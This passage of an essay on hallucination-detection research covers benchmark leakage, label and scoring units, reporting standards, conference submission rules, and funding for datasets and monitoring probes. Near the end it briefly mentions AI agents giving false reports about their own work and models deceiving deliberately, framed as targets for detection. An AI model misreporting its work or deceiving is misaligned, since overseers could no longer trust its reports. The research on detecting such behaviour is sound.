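### Fresh questions for every run

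*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) addresses leakage, the risk that test questions end up in a model's training data, by generating new questions for each run. For its short-answer task, a program draws 5,000 Wikipedia pages at ten levels of difficulty, and a language model writes a question and a reference answer from one section of each page. In a checked subset, 2.8% of the reference answers were wrong. The tested models' scores varied by about one percentage point between runs.

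HalluLens measures how often models hallucinate and doesn't compare detectors, but detection researchers could use its questions. With 5,000 answers, half of them wrong, a detector's AUROC of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.006.

Bang and colleagues' definition of hallucination would leave out misconceptions learned from the training data, though, which are a likely source of confident errors. They count an answer as a hallucination only if it conflicts with the training data or the input.

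### Knowing which scores are comparable

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort existing benchmarks by three features: where the errors came from, which types of error the labels distinguish, and what unit of text the annotators marked. The errors may occur naturally, be provoked, for example by withholding a needed document, or be written on purpose. The unit may be a whole response, a single claim, or a stretch of text.

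The unit that annotators mark can by itself change a detector's score greatly. Suppose a detector flags "2002" in "She was born in 2002". Its character-level F1 is 1.00 if the annotator marked only the year, but 0.33 if the annotator marked the whole sentence, because the detector found only 4 of the 20 characters. In Belikova and Rykov's example, the same prediction scores between 0.27 and 1.00 depending on the unit and the measure used with it.

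One paper proposes a new measure that gives full credit when the text a detector flags lies inside a marked stretch. The paper also shows that a detector can get a perfect score by flagging a single character in each marked stretch, so it recommends reporting the new measure alongside a measure of overlap.

### Have newer datasets replaced TriviaQA?

RAGTruth, published in 2024, is the best test of whether a new dataset changes what researchers do, and it has caught on among those who check answers against sources. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses all three of its tasks. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses only the question-answering part, and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines RAGTruth with two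 other datasets, one of them about car manuals.

Researchers nevertheless still use TriviaQA, including Kamat and colleagues in June 2026 and Deng and colleagues in October. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* surveys 159 papers on uncertainty methods, of which 146 test whether a score predicts that an answer is correct and only 11 test whether it predicts that a source supports the answer. The survey includes papers older than RAGTruth, so it can't show a trend, but the recent papers suggest that researchers have added RAGTruth to the older datasets rather than replacing them.

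One reason is that RAGTruth is poorly suited to uncertainty methods. Its human labels apply to stored responses from 2023 models, but an uncertainty method needs probabilities or fresh samples from the model that wrote the answer. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for detectors, left uncertainty methods out of its RAGTruth comparison for this reason. To include them, it had a current model write new answers to questions from SQuAD 2.0, which meant going back to an older short-answer dataset.

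Li and colleagues had current models write new answers for RAGTruth, but they then had to replace the human labels with an LLM judge's. This is less of a problem for TriviaQA, because its short reference answers let a judge label any new model's answers fairly reliably. A dataset that replaced TriviaQA would need to be just as easy to relabel for new models.

Detectors are different in the areas where RAGTruth caught on. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, almost all the uncertainty methods for checking whether a source supports an answer use attention or other internal steps of the model's computation. In SIRIN, the best detector on RAGTruth was a 4-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to judge answers. Its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.94 on the three tasks, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the best probes. New tasks can therefore change which methods look worth building, although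 these researchers may have chosen the task before the dataset.

A new benchmark can reuse old questions. *HalluScan* (2026) samples 50 questions each from TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With 50 answers per model on each dataset, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.06 even if half the answers are wrong.

### What helps a benchmark spread

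Working code seems to help. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code of 31 safety benchmarks released between November 2022 and November 2024, 13 of which concerned hallucination. Only 39% of the code repositories ran without changes.

Benchmarks whose code ran as supplied had significantly more citations for their age, as did those by prominent researchers. Standard measures of code quality made no detectable difference. Citations are an imperfect measure of use, and a popular benchmark may attract more people to fix its code. Still, the finding fits with how detection researchers copy set-ups from earlier papers. Someone who releases a dataset should also release a script that generates the answers, labels them and runs the usual baselines.

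### Objections to building more benchmarks

A new benchmark can stop being useful, as older ones have. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that at least one model family had passed 80% accuracy on nearly every reasoning benchmark released before 2025. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks and classed nearly half as saturated, meaning they no longer separate the best models.

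That share depends heavily on their formula, which replaces the number of questions with its square root. The formula treats a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the best model scored 90% and the fifth best 88%, the formula would give a high saturation score, though the two would be easy to tell apart with ordinary statistics. When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the order of the benchmarks changed little.

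They also found that expert-written benchmarks last longer and that hiding the test data makes little difference. The second finding is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden test data.

RAGTruth is already developing some of TriviaQA's problems. One paper reports 900 responses in its question-answering test set, and another reports 875. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes no direct comparison with other detectors because their training data, settings and measures differ.

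If a model has memorised leaked test answers, it makes fewer errors, so the test measures detectors less precisely. A detector gains an unfair advantage only if it is itself a language model that has memorised the reference answers. Fresh questions reduce both problems, but the answer to a new question about an old Wikipedia page can still be a fact that the model has memorised.

The most serious objection to better benchmarks is their cost. A person needs about seven minutes to read 9,300 characters. If judging an answer takes eight minutes in all and three people judge each of 3,000 answers, the work takes 1,200 hours, or $24,000 at an assumed $20 an hour. The computing for a basic detection experiment costs at most a few hundred dollars. One group can pay for the labels and share them, but someone has to pay for new labels whenever researchers want answers from a newer model.

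### A reporting standard for any dataset

Better reporting can fix some of the field's problems without a new dataset. The table lists six things every detection paper could report, each with a false conclusion that reporting it would have prevented.

| What to report | False conclusion it would have prevented |
|---|---|
| The scores of answer length and text similarity used as detectors | eRank detects hallucinations well, because it scored 0.925 with Mistral on NQ-Open. (Answer length scored 0.934.) |
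| How often the labels agree with people | EigenScore improves on semantic entropy. (It led under ROUGE-L labels and trailed under an LLM judge that agreed better with people.) |
| A confidence interval for the gain | Phrase frequencies improve detection on TriviaQA. (The gain was 0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 2.6.) |
| Results on an unseen dataset and model family | The SAPLMA probe recognises false statements in general. (Perplexity beat it on unfamiliar data.) |
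| Results on confident errors | Semantic entropy's score of 0.71 to 0.79 on TriviaQA will hold for common misconceptions. (It scored 0.54 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA.) |
| Computing time and labelled examples needed | SelfCheckGPT's extra samples make it more accurate than perplexity. (Perplexity matched it in a hundredth of the time.) |

The text-similarity control matters most for ready-made answers, while the length control takes minutes to run on any dataset.

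To check the labels, a researcher could draw 300 answers at random and judge them by hand, which takes ten hours at two minutes each. If the labelling rule is wrong 10% of the time, this sample estimates the error rate to within about 3.4 percentage points. The paper should report the error rate separately for short and long answers, to show any length bias.

A confidence interval for the gain is also easy to compute. The researcher draws questions from the test set at random, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the original, and then recalculates the difference between the two detectors' scores. After a thousand repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. It doesn't correct for picking the formula that happened to score best out of many, so researchers should also report how many they tried.

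A probe has to be retrained for each new model, so for a fair test on a second model family, researchers should fix every other choice, such as which layer to read, before seeing the results. Tests on an unseen dataset should use the original probe without retraining.

To measure performance on confident errors, a researcher can keep only the questions where all ten sampled answers agree in meaning and calculate the AUROC on those. Discrete semantic entropy gives all these answers a score of zero, so its AUROC is 0.5. A detector that does better must be using information other than agreement among samples. The test set has to be large, since only some wrong answers will qualify.

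*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* covers 146 papers on correctness, 81 of which report only ranking measures such as AUROC. Such papers could add one line giving the share of errors the detector catches when it wrongly flags 5% of correct answers.

A small group could do all of this. Repeating the experiment on a second model family would roughly double the computing bill, and the label check would take a day or two. But the standard is voluntary unless conferences enforce it, and a paper could meet every item and still test only trivia questions.

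## What could reviewers, conferences and funders change?

A conference could make the reporting standard compulsory by adding it to the checklist authors already fill in. NeurIPS (2026) requires every paper to include a checklist on topics such as reproducibility, transparency and ethics. However, its *Main Track Handbook* tells reviewers that a "no" to some questions is "typically not grounds for rejection". This leniency makes sense because authors who expect punishment for an honest "no" have a reason to answer "yes". But it also means that a detection paper can be accepted even when its checklist discloses that it has no confidence interval.

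The evidence that checklists work is limited. In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy encouraging authors to release their code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to about three quarters. Because both changes were introduced at the same time, nobody can tell how much of the increase the checklist caused. A paper can also release its code and still make an unfair comparison.

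A checklist affects which projects researchers choose only if reviewers reject papers because of it. In the invented example, a researcher on a three-year contract could expect to publish six papers by working on new scores, or two by working on new datasets. The extra checks would add only a few days of work per score, so they would hardly change those numbers. But if the checks showed that half of the gains were no larger than chance, and reviewers rejected those papers, the researcher could expect only three papers from new scores.

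Reviewers have little time to check every item. AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics, is trying software for part of the job. Every paper submitted to its 2027 meeting gets an AI-generated review that checks for factual problems, such as unsupported claims and mismatches in the experiments. The review includes no score, and human reviewers see it only after writing their own. A similar tool could check whether a detection paper reports answer length as a baseline, which is much easier than judging the paper's importance.

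### Judging a study before its results

With a registered report, researchers submit their question and method for review before they run the study. If reviewers accept the plan, the journal promises to publish the results, whatever they are, as long as the researchers follow it. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that this removes the preference for positive results and lets reviewers correct a bad design before anyone has paid for the experiment.

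Psychology has tried registered reports on a large scale. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) credits them with getting more null findings published. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 44% of 71 registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Part of that gap may arise because psychologists choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt.

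Machine learning has less experience with preregistration than some other fields. NeurIPS hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 that accepted papers before researchers ran the experiments. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) notes that such schemes are hard to run because they need teams of qualified reviewers. It favours simple preregistration, in which researchers only file a time-stamped plan. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) argues that strict preregistration is probably impractical because people develop models by trial and error.

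A detection experiment can take a few hours, so a researcher could run it in secret and then register the formula that scored best. This would be harder if the organisers generated the test questions only after accepting the plan, which a benchmark like HalluLens makes possible.

Registered reports suit dataset projects better than score projects, because a late rejection wastes more work. In the example, a dataset takes nine months and reviewers accept half of them, so each published dataset takes 18 months of work. If planning takes one of the nine months and reviewers accept half of the plans, each published dataset takes two months of planning and eight months of further work, or 10 months in total. The same change would cut the time per published score from six months to four. Work on scores would still produce more papers in the same time, but 2.5 times as many instead of three times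 as many. The gap might shrink further, since reviewers would have to ask whether a new variant of semantic entropy would be interesting if it failed.

*Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), from a meeting on information access research, recommends a milder version, in which reviewers first judge a finished paper with its results removed and see the full paper only if they accept it in principle. This wouldn't save dataset builders any time, but it would stop reviewers from excusing a dull question because the AUROC is high.

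### Room for refutations and negative results

*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the largest conferences create a track for papers that challenge earlier ones. The track would have its own review criteria, link each critique to the paper it criticises and give the criticised researchers a chance to respond. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that critiques struggle in ordinary review because many reviewers don't care about the criticised work, and a few have ties to it. In one of their examples, a researcher found that a new training method had beaten a badly tuned baseline, but described the error only on Twitter because the field wouldn't value a paper about it. They acknowledge that some of their evidence is anecdotal.

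NeurIPS adopted parts of this idea in 2026. Authors in the main track can now label a paper "Negative Results", though NeurIPS (2026) warns that the bar for significance and originality is high. One of the two papers it gives as examples showed that the usual explanations of why machine-learning models work on new data fail for neural networks. Few papers on failed hallucination detectors would meet that standard. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP suits them better and invites papers on faulty metrics, including LLM judges. However, a workshop paper usually counts for less in a job application.

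The second change is a track for reproducibility studies. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes how a small 2018 challenge to reproduce published results grew into an official part of the conference. The track's rules limit its use for hallucination detection. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a study must first pass review at the journal TMLR, appears in the journal's proceedings rather than the conference's, and must concern papers published in 2025 or later. Read literally, the date rule excludes a retest of the original papers on semantic entropy (2023) and EigenScore (2024), two of the field's most common baselines.

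Critics also make mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues mention researchers who published a refutation of a defence against adversarial examples, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. In hallucination detection, *PARALLAX* made a claim about RAGTruth that its own main table contradicted. Critiques in a refutation track would need to meet the same reporting standard as papers on new detectors.

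New tracks can also attract a lot of weak work. The NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view, began in 2025 and accepted 40 of the 496 papers it fully considered that year (NeurIPS, 2025). In 2026, Pangram's detector of AI-written text gave 273 of the track's 969 submissions its maximum score, according to NeurIPS. A retest is harder to fake than an opinion because it needs code and results that others can check.

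Retesting a published result takes about as long as producing a new score, because the code and data already exist. If conferences gave equal credit for both, a student could switch to retesting without needing more time or money. Reforms that rely on new datasets don't have this advantage.

### Tracks for datasets and evaluation

NeurIPS reports that its dataset track received 1,995 submissions in 2025, up from 1,820 the year before, and that 84% of the accepted papers introduced a new dataset. For 2026 the organisers renamed it the Evaluations & Datasets track and widened its scope. NeurIPS now says that a submission need not "beat a baseline" and welcomes audits of existing tests, so a paper like *The Illusion of Progress* would clearly belong there.

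The track gives dataset builders a respected place to publish, but it doesn't shorten their projects or make anyone use the result. Since 2025 the track has required authors to put their data on a lasting public site with a machine-readable description, which makes a dataset easy to find and load but doesn't show that its labels are right. In a survey answered by 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers, 11% said they had judged datasets without opening them. With so few responses, the true share could be quite different.

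Longjohn and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to increase the reward for building datasets. Repositories could give every dataset a permanent identifier and its own citation, and count its downloads. Dataset builders could then show employers and funders how much others use their work, even when papers mention the dataset without citing it properly.

NeurIPS has also added a "Use-Inspired" category to its main track for work on a specific real-world need, which may help people who want to test detectors on realistic tasks. One of the papers NeurIPS gives as an example, on climate simulation, uses a single well-chosen dataset. A researcher could cite that guidance to defend testing a detector only on medical answers, without adding trivia datasets to satisfy reviewers.

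### Limits and fees on submissions

Other rules make quick papers less attractive. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues say they are targeting "thinly sliced contributions", or many papers with small variations on one theme. ICLR, AISTATS and ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main language-processing conferences, have set numerical limits. IJCAI-ECAI, a general AI conference, introduced a fee through its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025).

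| Venue | Main rule | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | It may reject very similar papers by overlapping authors | It may reject the papers of grossly negligent reviewers |
| ICML 2026 | An author's related submissions must cite and discuss each other | Authors of four or more papers must help with reviewing |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers per author | One paper per author without a co-author qualified to review |
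| AISTATS 2027 | 12 papers per author | Three for authors with no earlier paper at AISTATS, ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS |
| ACL Rolling Review, from October 2026 | 20 papers per author, 5 as first author | Guaranteed review only with a qualified volunteer, who can cover two papers |
| IJCAI-ECAI 2026 | $100 per paper | No fee if none of the authors is on another submission |

The rules on thin slicing apply to one author or overlapping groups of authors. Ten separate groups can each submit one variant of semantic entropy without breaking these rules, though the field gets the same ten variants as if one group had submitted them all.

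The general caps are too high to change most people's choices. ICLR reports that fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026. The researcher in the example finishes 12 scores in three years, or four a year, and could send them all to one conference. If AI agents cut the work to one month per score, the researcher could write 12 papers a year and still stay within most of these limits.

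Under a much tighter cap of four submissions in three years, the researcher could expect two publications from either new scores or datasets, but 147 citations from datasets compared with 40 from new scores. Some researchers would still prefer scores, because most of the expected citations for datasets depend on one becoming a standard test.

ACL Rolling Review's volunteer rule comes closer to such a cap. The volunteer has to vouch that the paper is ready for a leading conference. If a group has eight finished papers and only one qualified member, it must choose two to submit or find help elsewhere. It may choose its most important work, or the two papers most likely to be accepted, which could be ones that report new scores on familiar datasets.

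The fee is small compared with the three months of salary it takes to produce a new score, so it gives an institution little reason to submit fewer papers. A student who pays it personally will notice it more. The exemption doesn't always protect students, because if a supervisor is on two papers, the fee applies to both. IJCAI-ECAI spends the money on supporting reviewers, which could improve reviews even if the number of papers doesn't fall.

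Conferences have also begun to punish careless reviewers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) mentions 11 cases in which a paper was rejected because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, rejected 19 papers for similar reasons in 2025, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*. In January 2026, ACL Rolling Review's *Incentives 2026* announced automatic rejection for papers whose authors had not registered for their reviewing duties. These penalties may bring in more reviews on time, but reviewers can still meet the deadline and ask only for another baseline on TriviaQA.

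### What funders could pay for

Conferences can accept a finished dataset, but they don't pay the annotators. Two large calls for AI safety research in 2025 were open to work on reliable monitoring. In February, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals on 21 topics and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. One topic was activation monitoring, which uses probes to detect harmful behaviour. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million, offering grants of up to £1 million for topics including interpretability and monitoring. It announced 60 funded projects in February 2026.

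Neither call centred on hallucination, and another detector for trivia errors would fit both poorly. A probe that catches an agent's false reports about its own work would fit much better. Grants like these can change which project a researcher chooses because they fund the slow work before anyone knows whether it will succeed.

A small share of such a budget could make a difference to a field this size. By the earlier estimate, human labels for 3,000 long answers cost about $24,000. If nine months of a researcher's time costs $60,000, the project would cost $84,000, and 1% of Open Philanthropy's $40 million would pay for four or five such projects. Specialist labels cost much more. The same 1,200 hours of labelling would cost $180,000 if done by doctors at $150 an hour instead of $20.

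Paid labelling also saves time. If it cut a dataset project from nine months to five, the researcher in the example could finish seven projects instead of four in three years. The chance of creating at least one standard test would rise from 19% to 30%, and the expected number of papers from 2 to 3.5. That is still fewer than the six papers from new scores, so funding for labelling would help most alongside a job that lasts longer than three years. Funders would also have to keep paying for labelling as new models replace old ones.

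### A prize for catching confident errors

A prize could reward detectors that catch the errors uncertainty methods miss. As in the reporting standard, the organisers could test detectors only on questions where a model's sampled answers all agree. They would hide the correct labels and run the submitted detectors. Another way of measuring agreement among those samples would do no better than guessing, so it couldn't win.

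Confident errors are a minority of confident answers, so the test has to be large. If 200 of 2,000 confident answers were wrong, a detector's AUROC of 0.60 would have a standard error of about 0.022. A test of that size could show that the detector beats guessing, but it would be too small to rank two entrants whose scores differ by 0.02.

The organisers would also need to decide what a detector may use. An entrant could check each answer with a search engine, which is a sensible way to catch errors but does not show what the answering model has learned. Separate categories for detectors with and without outside information would keep both kinds of work in the contest.

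Funders can pay for better tests, as the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, did in 2025 when it awarded $250,000 to eight safety benchmarks in its SafeBench competition, with top prizes of $50,000. But prize money alone is a weak incentive. If 20 equally good teams compete for one $50,000 prize, each can expect $2,500, far less than a year's work costs. A fair contest would also need small grants for promising entrants at the start, so that students could afford to take part.

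### Access to closed models

Outside researchers can already test some detectors on closed models, and it doesn't have to cost much. Sampling ten answers to each of 4,000 questions would cost $120, assuming 300 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, though a model that reasons at length before answering could cost ten times as much. Free credits would therefore help students but wouldn't make a new kind of research possible.

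Probes need a model's activations, which researchers can't buy when a company keeps the model's weights private. The company could run an outsider's probe on its own model and return only the scores, without releasing the weights. This would take staff time and create some security risk. The company could also turn down studies likely to embarrass it, though this would be less of a problem if an independent body chose the studies.

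Large open models can partly substitute for the strongest closed ones. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University that lets researchers experiment remotely on the internals of large open models. A student without suitable hardware can use a service like this to test a probe on a model with 70 billion parameters. This removes one reason to test only on models with 8 billion, but results may still differ on the strongest closed models.

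### Who would lose, and would the effort succeed?

A student with one GPU can run the standard test. If conferences demanded human labels, long documents and several large models, some small groups would have to stop or join a richer partner. The new submission limits already put more pressure on newcomers. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers, but they describe many of them as excellent.

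ICLR admits that its limits may hurt junior researchers with a backlog of good papers and established researchers from other fields. It also warns that senior people may help newcomers get around the limits by lending their names to papers they didn't work on. ACL Rolling Review plans to match newcomers with mentors and to accept equivalent experience in place of the usual qualifications. How well the mentoring works will depend on how many mentors volunteer.

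Retests could give students another inexpensive way into the field. The University of Amsterdam has built a course around the reproducibility challenge, in which students try to reproduce published results. A student could similarly retest a well-known detector on a new model with better labels, for about the cost of testing a new formula. Conferences could then set stricter requirements for papers that claim a new detector without excluding people with small budgets.

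If researchers moved to harder problems, they would probably make progress soonest on long answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues showed that probes can do well there once someone has paid for suitable training data, so funding more and better labels is a reasonable bet. Confident errors are a riskier bet because SAPLMA's results on TruthfulQA don't settle whether probes can detect them. Detecting deliberate deception could be harder still, and progress may be as slow as it was on adversarial examples. A funder who supports this work should expect many failures and require grantees to publish them so that other groups don't repeat the same experiments.
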